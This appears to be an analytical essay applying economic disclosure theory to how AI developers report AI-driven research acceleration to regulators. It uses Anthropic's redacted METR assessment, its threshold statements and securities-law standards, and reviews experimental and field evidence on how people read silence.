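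Regulators rarely know how much a developer would lose by publishing, so a developer that would lose little can stay silent and be mistaken for one with real secrets, much as an informed developer can be mistaken for one that never measured. Suppose half of developers would lose 0.1 by publishing and the other half would lose 1.0, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The regulator's estimate after silence is then 2.29. Among the developers that would lose 0.1, 41% stay silent, compared with 10% if the regulator knew how much they would lose.

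The disclosure cost may also rise with a developer's acceleration figure, because a company whose research has barely sped up has few methods worth copying. Suppose the cost is zero for a developer at 1.0 and rises by one point for each point of acceleration, averaging 1.0 across the industry. If every developer instead had a cost of 1.0, none would publish and readers would interpret silence as 2.0. With the rising cost, developers below 1.67 publish, and readers should interpret silence as 2.33. A developer that says its evidence would show others how to speed up their research also implies that it has learned how to do so itself.

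### The case for and against Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR listed the types of evidence it could not discuss, which according to Bot Mutiny included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

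Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, responded on X. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. METR reported Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

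A safety regulator has some reason to sympathize with Anthropic, because a regulator worried about the pace of AI research across the industry should not want a leading company to publish instructions for going faster. Anthropic also left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on anything redacted. A company that wanted to hide a high figure would be very unlikely to leave in the estimate of about 2 and remove the supporting detail.

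The main objection to the redactions is that Anthropic alone judged what was sensitive, and no outsider could overrule it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, which it depends on. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. None of this shows that METR softened anything. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and some may not want to for these reasons.

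A regulator that trusts METR completely should not raise its estimate because of the redactions. METR saw the redacted evidence before it arrived at its figure of about 2, so adding something for the redactions would count that evidence twice. A regulator with doubts about METR should add a little. Suppose it is 80% confident in METR's figure of 2.0, and would otherwise treat Anthropic as a silent developer with a disclosure cost of 0.5, which means an estimate of 2.5. Its overall estimate is then 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.1.

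### Telling costly silence from unfavorable silence

The most direct test is to remove the harm that disclosure would cause and see whether the developer stays silent. A British House of Commons committee has begun such a test. In November 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She gave the same reason as before, accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

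Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this did not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety."

Rivals would not see a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. If confidentiality cut the disclosure cost in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, the cutoff would rise from 2.0 to 2.8. Most of the developers that refused to publish would then give the regulator their figures, and the regulator should raise its estimate from 2.5 to 2.9 for those that still refused.

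Anthropic's answer will be harder to interpret than that. The committee already has METR's main conclusion, and White says the company broadly agrees with it, so a second refusal would be weak evidence of whether acceleration is high. The company might doubt that a committee of politicians can protect material that competitors and foreign governments want, or worry that other parliaments would ask for the same thing. A refusal to show the report to a body with strong security, such as a government institute that already tests the company's models, would be much more suspicious.

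A regulator can also consider what kind of information is missing. A statement that models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before contains almost nothing that a rival could copy, so a developer that withholds even that number cannot easily blame competition. A description of a bottleneck that the developer has just removed could help rivals, but it is also what a safety regulator would most like to know, because removing a bottleneck can make progress jump. The regulator would expect the same silence about it from a company protecting a trade secret as from one hiding an alarming result.

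Another clue is whether a developer also withholds reassuring evidence. Disclosure can help rivals whether the figure is high or low, so a company worried only about rivals should redact sensitive details that make it look slow as readily as those that make it look fast. Outsiders can't check this for Anthropic, but METR can, because it has read both versions. It has said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that not all of it points toward faster acceleration. METR could also say whether a reader who saw everything would raise or lower their estimate, and by roughly how much. That would help competitors very little.

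## Can a developer tell the truth and still withhold?

A developer can withhold its acceleration figure while saying only true things. It can give a range instead of a number, publish whichever of several measures suits it, or repeat an old figure when it has a newer one. Whether the regulator can still infer the figure depends on how much the regulator knows about what else the developer could have said.

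### Ranges

Milgrom and Roberts's reply to a vague statement is to assume the worst value it allows. Suppose a developer whose acceleration is 1.5 says that it is "at most 2.0". A skeptical regulator takes this to mean 2.0, so being vague only hurts the developer. A developer at 2.0 can say the same thing, but the regulator's estimate is the same as if it had given the number. Grossman's apple seller had the same problem when he said "at least six".

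The reply assumes that the developer knows the exact number and chooses to be vague about it, but real estimates of acceleration are already imprecise. Most of METR's team settled on about 2 for Anthropic, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A regulator that always assumed the worst would treat that estimate as 3, and would punish the evaluators for being candid about their uncertainty.

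In *News Management and the Value of Firms*, Shin (1994) models a manager who must tell the truth but can withhold some of it. Shareholders don't know how much the manager knows, so when something is missing from the manager's account, they can't tell whether the manager is hiding it or never knew it. It would therefore be a mistake for them to assume the worst.

Suppose several developers can all prove that their acceleration is between 1.3 and 2.3. Half of them know nothing more precise, and their true figures average 1.8. The other half know their exact figures, which are spread evenly over the same range. This is Dye's model on a smaller scale, with p = 0.5 and "the range is all we have" as the excuse. The regulator should estimate 1.89 for any developer that reports only the range. Developers with exact figures below 1.89 publish them, and the other 41% of those with exact figures report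 only the range. The regulator therefore underestimates a developer at 2.2 by 0.31.

### One measure out of many

A company with several measures of its own acceleration can publish only the one it likes best. In Milgrom's version of the problem, a salesman shows a few pieces of data and the buyer assumes the rest are no better. The buyer can infer this because he knows how many pieces there are. A regulator usually doesn't know how many measures a developer has, or what they are.

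Suppose half of developers have one measure of acceleration and the other half have four. Each measure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0, independently of the others. The regulator wants to know the average of each developer's measures. Each developer publishes a single headline figure, and those with four measures choose the lowest. One developer's headline figure is 1.5.

If the regulator knew that the developer had only this measure, its estimate would be 1.5. If it knew that there were three others, it would assume that they lay between 1.5 and 3.0, with an average of 2.25, and it would estimate an average of 2.06 across all four. Since it doesn't know which is true, it has to weigh the two cases by their probability. A figure as low as 1.5 is more likely to be the lowest of four than a single draw, so the regulator should put the chance of four measures at 63%, which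 gives an estimate of 1.85. This is too high if the developer had one measure and too low if it picked the lowest of four.

Assuming the worst doesn't help much here, because the developer might always have another measure. A regulator could treat every missing measure as a 3.0, but it would have to decide how many were missing.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of communication in the laboratory. An informed sender tried to influence a receiver by choosing which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. Choosing favorable evidence often distorted communication more than holding evidence back did, as the paper's theory predicted. Some receivers did not fully allow for the sender having picked what they saw. In the example above, a receiver who ignored this completely would take the 1.5 at face value.

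AI developers can choose among many measures, which can differ widely even when they describe the same research. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, worked backwards from a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace of progress. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for all of the extra speed. If computing power was responsible for a third to a half of past progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.

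Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, finding them 2 to 3 times as fast requires labor to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast to sustain the doubled pace. She stresses that this is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12 times staff reported in informal polls. On her assumptions, a company could truthfully describe the same situation as a twofold, threefold or tenfold acceleration.

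The choice of measure matters for individual models too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's capability index put this model only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On another test, which asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the released model Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both results, but a company could make its progress look slower or faster by reporting only one of them.

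Publishing an unrepresentative measure is less of a problem if the developer says what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff produced, and added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Readers can then discount the number, though they don't know by how much.

A list of measures can also leave out the one a regulator most wants. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three for public use: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. All three bear on risk, and the company gave a snapshot of its own numbers. But none measures how fast models improve compared with an earlier period. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of that pace, so a regulator that knew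 only the list would have been wrong to infer that the company was hiding it.

### Old figures

An old figure may be a poor guide to the present even if it was accurate when published. Suppose a developer published an acceleration of 1.6 a year ago and still quotes it. The regulator thinks acceleration has since risen by between 0 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, and that there is a 75% chance the developer has measured it again. The regulator can start from the old figure, but the developer is silent about the increase. By the same calculation as before, the regulator should assume an increase of two thirds of the maximum, or 0.53, and read the old 1.6 as a current 2.13. If the regulator were certain that the developer had measured again, it would assume a current acceleration of 2.4.

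Some delays in disclosure aren't meant to hide anything. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to July 15 because the company needs time to write and review it. Such delays matter more when progress is fast. Mowshowitz says a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

Release dates can hide a further delay. METR found it useful to know when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, because a model can help with research long before its public release, or without ever being released. As Brinsa notes, an outsider who goes by product launches may still be looking at the previous generation. An acceleration figure based only on released models could therefore be accurate and recent but still lag behind the research it is supposed to describe.

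### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report is the best-documented case of a developer giving the public a vaguer statement than it gave an evaluator. Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In the report, the company called this doubling a potential early warning and said it mainly had in mind a far more extreme danger, in which AI research compounds until a single year brings at least a thousandfold gain.

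In the public version, as Brinsa quotes it, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come mainly from other causes, but believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

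METR received a private version of the report as part of its wider assessment of Anthropic. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR did its own calculation from the private numbers and got 1.97 for one leading indicator.

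METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. But Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. So METR's criticism was mainly about how much the public wording conveyed, since both organizations thought the acceleration was probably somewhat below the threshold.

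A reader who followed Milgrom and Roberts would have assumed the worst value consistent with the public wording, "less than 2", and so guessed just below 2, close to the 1.97 that METR calculated. A more casual reader might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5.

Even the skeptical reader would have missed that "less than 2" described an estimate, which might be wrong, and not a limit on the true acceleration. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is 2 or higher. Anthropic's own probability would have been lower, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high. It was still large enough for the company to mention in private, and a regulator would have wanted to know about it.

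A regulator can also use the distance from the trigger to estimate how long it has to prepare. Developers at 1.5 and 1.97 can both truthfully say "less than 2", but if acceleration rises by 0.1 every three months, the first is fifteen months away from a trigger of 2 and the second is about four weeks away.

There are good reasons not to make too much of this episode. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, and the company gave METR the fuller version and let it publish both the 1.97 figure and the criticism. Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the report's arguments, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming, provided the company is not silently omitting the worst of it. Readers can't check that condition from the report, even though it is 186 pages long.

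### The threshold in the securities filing

Anthropic discussed the same threshold that autumn in the documents for its planned share sale. Between October 26 and November 10, it revised them twice and published documentation for a new model, Mythos 5.2. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
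| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 documentation | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The determination in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and the company said it was not based on what it had observed from current models. The determination is compatible with the statement about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, which concerned a single model rather than where the research is heading. It is also compatible with the August report, which covered an earlier period and relied on indicators of what had already happened. The sequence of documents alone doesn't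 show why the company's wording changed.

Anthropic's policy applies if the company expects a doubling, not only if it observes one, because the measurements arrive late. A model's benchmark scores reflect research that its developers did months before, so a company that waited for the scores would learn about an acceleration only after working at the new speed for some time.

A number close to 2 does not decide the matter either way, because each of the policy's conditions requires judgment. According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace with what the company would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. Cotra read the public METR assessment, but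 not the unredacted one, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

A model would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic estimated that a model would reach that point at a score of about 85% on the test of solved research problems, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's November 10 conclusion than about the reasons for it. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its redactions kept its forecasts out of METR's assessment. A regulator can treat the announcement as informative because it is a fairly damaging thing for a company to say about itself. But the regulator can't convert it into a figure, since "We expect at least a doubling" covers a factor of 2.1 as well as a factor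 of 5.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of plans. It intends to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behavior systematically, and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A regulator that set its own threshold might demand much more, which would give developers a stronger reason to stay below the threshold or to appear to be below it.

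### Why a trigger can keep everyone silent

A trigger changes what a developer gains by publishing. Suppose again that acceleration is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0, that every developer has measured its own, and that publishing is free. The regulator imposes safeguards if its estimate is 2.4 or higher, and otherwise does nothing. Developers care only about avoiding the safeguards.

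If nobody publishes, the regulator's estimate for each developer is the average, 2.0, so it acts against none of them. A developer at 1.2 gains nothing by publishing, because it is already safe, and one at 2.8 would only risk action. Complete silence can therefore last indefinitely, even though p is 1 and everyone knows it. In the original argument, the slowest developers started the unraveling because they wanted a lower estimate, but here a lower estimate wouldn't help them.

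Partial disclosure is also a possible outcome. If every developer below 2.4 publishes for some other reason, the silent ones are all between 2.4 and 3.0, with an average of 2.7. The regulator acts against them, which gives the slower developers a reason to keep publishing. Both outcomes sustain themselves, so knowing the trigger and the developers' motives isn't enough to predict which will occur.

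The silent outcome holds even if most developers below the trigger disclose. Developers above the trigger of 2.4 make up 30% of the total and average 0.3 above it. Those below it average 1.7, which is 0.7 below the trigger, so fewer than half as many slow developers as fast ones are enough to bring the silent group's average down to 2.4. If more than about 18% of the developers below the trigger, chosen at random, stay silent, they protect all of those above it. They may stay silent out of habit or on a lawyer's advice, with no intention of helping anyone. A small disclosure cost would make silence more attractive to them.

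When developers may not have measured their acceleration, silence can be safe whatever the others do. The minimum principle gives the highest estimate that silence can justify for each value of p. In this example, the earlier formula for it simplifies to

c = 1 + 2/(1 + √(1 − p))

Setting c equal to 2.4 gives √(1 − p) = 2/1.4 − 1 ≈ 0.43, and so p ≈ 0.82. If the regulator is less than 82% sure that a developer has a figure, no pattern of disclosure by other developers can raise its estimate after silence to 2.4. Silence then never sets off the trigger. For a trigger T above the average, the general condition is

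p < 1 − ((3 − T)/(T − 1))²

| Trigger | Silence never sets it off if p is below |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 2.4 | 0.82 |
| 2.6 | 0.94 |
| 2.8 | 0.99 |

A high trigger spares developers unnecessary safeguards, but it requires near-certainty before a regulator can act on silence. The earlier rough estimate of p, based on eight leading developers, was 0.61 if only three had published. At that value, a developer could stay silent without setting off any trigger above 2.23.

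A regulator that looks only at the average can leave alone many developers that are above the trigger, as in the earlier example with a trigger of 2.5. If p is 0.75 and every informed developer below 2.4 publishes, the silent developers average 2.33, but 63% of them are at 2.4 or above.

The regulator could act whenever a developer is more likely than not to be above 2.4. If the slower informed developers publish, silence would then lead it to act once p exceeded about 0.57. Complete silence would still be possible, however, because if no developer published, the regulator would put each one's chance of being above 2.4 at 30%, the share of all developers above that level, which is too low for it to act.

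Triggers also make vague statements more attractive. A developer at 1.2 and one at 2.3 can both say "below 2.4", which is all that matters under the regulator's rule. If the statement is credible, neither has a reason to add anything. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" likewise addressed whether a threshold had been reached.

The argument changes again if the developer controls the trigger. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold before the August report. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was harder to parse but fine. He also expects any leading company, including Anthropic, to change or get around a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if it had crossed one if a model is obviously risky but technically below the line. If he is right, a company's statement that it is below its own threshold is partly a judgment about whether there is a problem, so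 a regulator can't translate it directly into a figure.

### How hard is the evidence?

All of this assumes that a developer can blur or withhold its figure but not fake it. Some acceleration figures are much harder to fake than others. A dated benchmark score is fairly hard to fake, because an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test. A count of the code written by a company's staff is also easy to audit, even if it is hard to interpret.

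An estimate of acceleration is less definite, because it depends on how an analyst chooses to calculate it. Suppose a company's capability index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI contributed much, with a fastest sustained pace of 12, and now rises by 19. The acceleration is 1.9 compared with the average and about 1.6 compared with the fastest period, and neither number is false. METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

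This freedom does no harm if the regulator knows how developers use it. METR's lowest alternative estimate is 0.8 below its main estimate of 1.9. If every developer chose an analysis that lowered its figure by 0.8, the regulator could add 0.8 back. If only some developers do this, the regulator can't tell which figures to correct. Suppose half publish their main estimate, half subtract 0.8, and the regulator sees a published 1.1. The developer's main estimate is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, so the regulator's estimate is 1.5. A candid developer therefore looks worse than it is, and has a reason to choose its analysis more strategically next time.

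Survey results are weaker evidence still, since the company chooses the questions, the respondents and how to count the answers. METR objected to the survey in Anthropic's February report, and also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company could therefore accurately report how far its research was from full automation and still tell a regulator little about acceleration.

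Forecasts are the hardest evidence to check. When a company announces that it expects its pace to double, no measurement can yet prove it wrong. The statement can still be credible if making it hurts the company, as admitting that it has met a safety threshold may. But a company that stays silent about its expectations, or says that they are modest, gives a regulator almost nothing to check until the models arrive. The unraveling argument doesn't apply to evidence like this, because a developer with alarming expectations can claim reassuring ones.

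### Half-truths and omissions in law

American securities law makes some of these statements harder to fake by punishing companies that mislead investors. Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule, forbids false statements of material facts, which are facts a reasonable investor would consider important. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's statements misleading.

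In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether saying nothing could break this rule. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss this in its filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that other securities regulations required the company to disclose the risk.

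The Court ruled unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another regulation required the disclosure, but a half-truth does. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

A developer that has never spoken about its acceleration hasn't told a half-truth, but one that publishes a low figure and omits a higher one that would change its meaning comes closer to doing so. The line is hard to draw in practice. A critic of the "less than a factor of 2" statement could argue that investors also needed to know that the company thought a higher factor was plausible. A defender could reply that the statement matched the company's best estimate, and that the company had warned that it was less confident than before. An investor would also have to show that the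 omission was material and that the company acted with intent or at least recklessness. Investors might well have welcomed a higher acceleration, which would make it harder to prove that the wording lost them money.

If the law requires a developer that publishes one measure to publish them all, some developers that used to publish a misleading figure will publish none. Suppose a developer has four measures, the lowest of which is 1.5 and the average of which is 2.06. When it could publish the 1.5 alone, the regulator's estimate was 1.85. If it has to publish all four, the estimate rises to 2.06. The developer will then prefer to say nothing if the regulator reads silence as 2.0, because that gives it a lower estimate. The law still makes published figures more trustworthy, and a developer with a single measure of 1.5 gets the estimate it deserves.

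Filings for a share sale face a stricter standard. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement takes effect without a material fact that the rules required it to state. The Court noted in *Macquarie* that Section 11 covers pure omissions, unlike Rule 10b-5(b). No rule specifically requires a company to state how much AI speeds up its research, so Section 11 would apply only if a more general requirement, such as the duty to describe known trends, covered that information.

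Section 11 also covers some statements about expectations. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that told investors it expected little acceleration, while its own forecasts showed a great deal, would be taking a legal risk. The risk would be much lower if it said the same thing in a blog post before it had public shareholders.

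These laws protect investors, so they help a safety regulator only when the fact it wants to know would also matter to investors.

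## Do people draw the skeptical inference in practice?

Most people don't draw the skeptical inference, at least at first. In laboratory experiments, people who see no evidence tend to assume the hidden value is roughly average, and they grow more suspicious only after repeatedly learning what it was. Moviegoers seem to make the same mistake. Stock-market investors judge silent companies more harshly, perhaps sometimes too harshly. A regulator knows more than most of the people in these studies, but it rarely gets the feedback that made some of them more skeptical.

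### A game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game. A sender sees a secret number and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher guess, so a high number is good news here, unlike a high acceleration figure. In theory, receivers should read silence as the lowest number.

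The senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' guesses were consistent with their stated beliefs about the hidden numbers, and many receivers really did think those numbers were better than they were.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a version of the game with whole numbers from 1 to 5. Senders showed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. Receivers who were shown no number guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence carried no information.

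The two disclosure rates give a rough idea of how large the mistake was. If each number came up equally often, senders showed about 84% of the 3s, 4s and 5s, and about 78% of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. The hidden numbers then averaged about 2, or somewhat less if senders hid 1s more often than 2s. Receivers therefore guessed about one point too high on a five-point scale, so a sender with a 2 could expect a guess of about 3 by saying nothing.

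When Jin, Luca and Martin showed participants the outcome after each round, the gap between theory and behavior tended to disappear as people learned. Two older experiments, by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) and by King and Wallin (1991), had also traced the failure of unraveling mainly to unsophisticated receivers, and Farina and Leccese report the same improvement with experience in those experiments. Senders can also contribute to the failure. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), a computer played the receiver, which ruled out naive inference, but some senders still failed to disclose when they should have.

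Farina and Leccese also gave some senders two numbers instead of one, and let them show both, either or neither. They expected a receiver who saw only one number to wonder why the other was hidden. Senders expected this too, and the share of 1s and 2s they showed doubled to 33.4%. But receivers were no more suspicious, and still guessed close to 3 for a hidden number. A developer might likewise publish more because it expects a regulator to be suspicious, even if the regulator is not. This would probably not last once the developer saw how the regulator responded.

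A regulator that is skeptical, but not enough, would make a smaller version of the receivers' mistake. Suppose again that acceleration is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0 and that every developer has measured its own. The regulator's estimate starts at the overall average of 2.0 and moves only part of the way toward the silent developers' true average.

| How far the regulator moves | Estimate after silence | True average of silent developers | Developers that are silent |
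|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 33% |
| 80% | 2.67 | 2.83 | 17% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | At most the fastest |

A regulator that moves halfway arrives at an estimate of 2.33, and a third of informed developers withhold their figures. Dye's model gives the same two results when p is 0.75. The estimate is right on average in Dye's model, but here it is too low for every silent developer above the cutoff. So one can't tell from the amount of withholding whether a regulator is being sensibly cautious or too trusting.

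### When the sender may have nothing to show

Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, studied senders that could claim to have no information, as in Dye's model. Participants played competing firms that might or might not learn whether demand for their products was high or low. A firm that learned the level of demand could prove it to its rival, but a firm that learned nothing couldn't prove that it didn't know.

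The news a firm wants its rival to hear depends on how the firms compete. When firms choose how much to produce, a firm wants its rival to think demand is low and cut back, and participants disclosed low demand significantly more often than high demand. When firms set prices, a firm wants its rival to think demand is high and charge more, and participants disclosed high demand more often. The pattern held whether one firm or both could disclose, whether or not the two were equally likely to be informed, and whether they sold identical or different products. Participants' later decisions about output and prices were also largely consistent with the theory.

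In a second study from 1991, King and Wallin left investors unsure whether the seller of an asset was informed. Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) tested a similar game. Farina and Leccese describe the results of both as broadly in line with the theory.

The theory may do better here partly because it requires less inference from people. Suppose informed developers expect a trusting regulator and publish only figures below 2.0, and the regulator does read silence as 2.0. If every developer is informed, the silent ones average 2.5, so the regulator is wrong by 0.5. If p is 0.75, they average 2.30 and the error is 0.30. If p is 0.5, the error is 0.17. The regulator is equally naive in all three cases, but as p falls, more of the silent developers have nothing to publish, which brings the true average closer to 2.0.

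These experiments leave little doubt that senders will use lack of information as an excuse when they can. They are weaker evidence of how a regulator would judge, because a rival choosing its output has different concerns and may have learned the state of demand for itself.

### Films that critics didn't see

Hollywood studios normally show a film to critics before it opens. When they don't, the first moviegoers must choose without reviews, but reviews appear within days, so researchers can check whether the silence was bad news. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue.

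The follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), covers 1,414 films released between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld roughly 10% of them from critics before release. Critics scored all of those films below 67 out of 100, with an average of 30, so moviegoers would have been right to be suspicious. If they had been suspicious enough, a withheld film would have earned no more than a reviewed film of the same quality.

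Viewers also seem to have been disappointed. On the Internet Movie Database, they rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality. The extra revenue was smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available. Both patterns fit the explanation that moviegoers overestimated the films' quality.

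The extra revenue could still have another cause. Studios never withheld a very good film in this period, and they presumably chose films that had something to gain, such as a bad film with an excellent trailer. Brown and colleagues reasoned that studios would spend more on marketing such a film, but unusually heavy marketing went with lower revenue for withheld films. They also matched withheld films with others that studios had been about as likely to withhold, which gave a larger difference of 35% to 55%. They found no clear effect for 2000–2005 alone, so the evidence that withholding raised revenue comes mainly from 2006–2009.

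Studios withheld about 6% of films from critics in the earlier period and 18% in the later one. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated how skeptical moviegoers would be, and then noticed that unreviewed films often did fine. Moviegoers learned more slowly, although they could find out every week how good the withheld films were.

To describe this, the researchers fitted a model in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Suppose film quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A moviegoer who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average, at 50. One who takes a single step realizes that studios would then withhold everything below 50, and so assumes 25. Those who take more steps allow for a mixture of simpler moviegoers and arrive at lower numbers. The model fitted the data better than one in which everyone reasons all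 the way to 0. The estimated number of steps for moviegoers was close to what laboratory experiments find, particularly in 2000–2005. For studios, it was very high in the earlier period and lower in the later one, when they seem to have adjusted to their audience.

A regulator that takes no steps of skeptical inference reads silence as an acceleration of 2.0, and one that takes a single step reads it as 2.5. When every developer is informed, the fastest quarter have a reason to stay silent even under the second regulator.

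### Salad dressings, health plans and restaurants

Before US law required nutrition labels on most foods, producers chose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket sales data to study salad dressings before and after the change. All low-fat dressings already had labels, and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had begun, and a shopper could infer from a missing label that a dressing was not low-fat.

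The later steps did not. The unlabeled dressings still differed widely in fat content, and once labels were compulsory, the fattiest ones lost sales. Shoppers therefore learned something from the labels that they hadn't inferred from their absence, but this doesn't prove that they were naive. Suppose unlabeled dressings contained between 6 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly assumed an average of 12 but couldn't tell which dressings had more. Compulsory labels would still reduce sales of a dressing with 18 grams and increase sales of one with 6.

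Competition does not reliably lead to full disclosure. Jin's study of American health maintenance organizations, *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (2005), found that plans used voluntary disclosure to set themselves apart from their competitors, and that they had less incentive to disclose in highly competitive markets. The study is more about which plans disclosed than about how patients judged those that didn't.

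Some restaurants that would have earned an A for hygiene have declined to have their grade posted. Since October 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, have been able to choose whether the county posts a letter grade after each routine inspection. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about 65,000 of these inspections and found that restaurants had agreed to a posted grade in only 58%. In 49% of the inspections where they declined, the restaurant would have received an A. A diner who assumed the worst about an ungraded restaurant would therefore have been wrong at least about half the time.

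Restaurants with an A were more likely to post their grades than those with a B, and those with a B more likely than those with a C or D, as the theory predicts. Among the A restaurants, however, the cleanest were less likely to post than those that barely qualified. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, in which someone with a strong reputation stays silent to stand apart from those who need to prove themselves. A restaurant with excellent online reviews and a clean history gains little from posting an A that many weaker restaurants also have. Restaurants with good reviews and records were indeed less likely to post, but only in the A group.

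The researchers also tested whether restaurants stayed silent to avoid having to disclose again later, the concern that made developers cautious in the earlier two-year example. They found no evidence of this.

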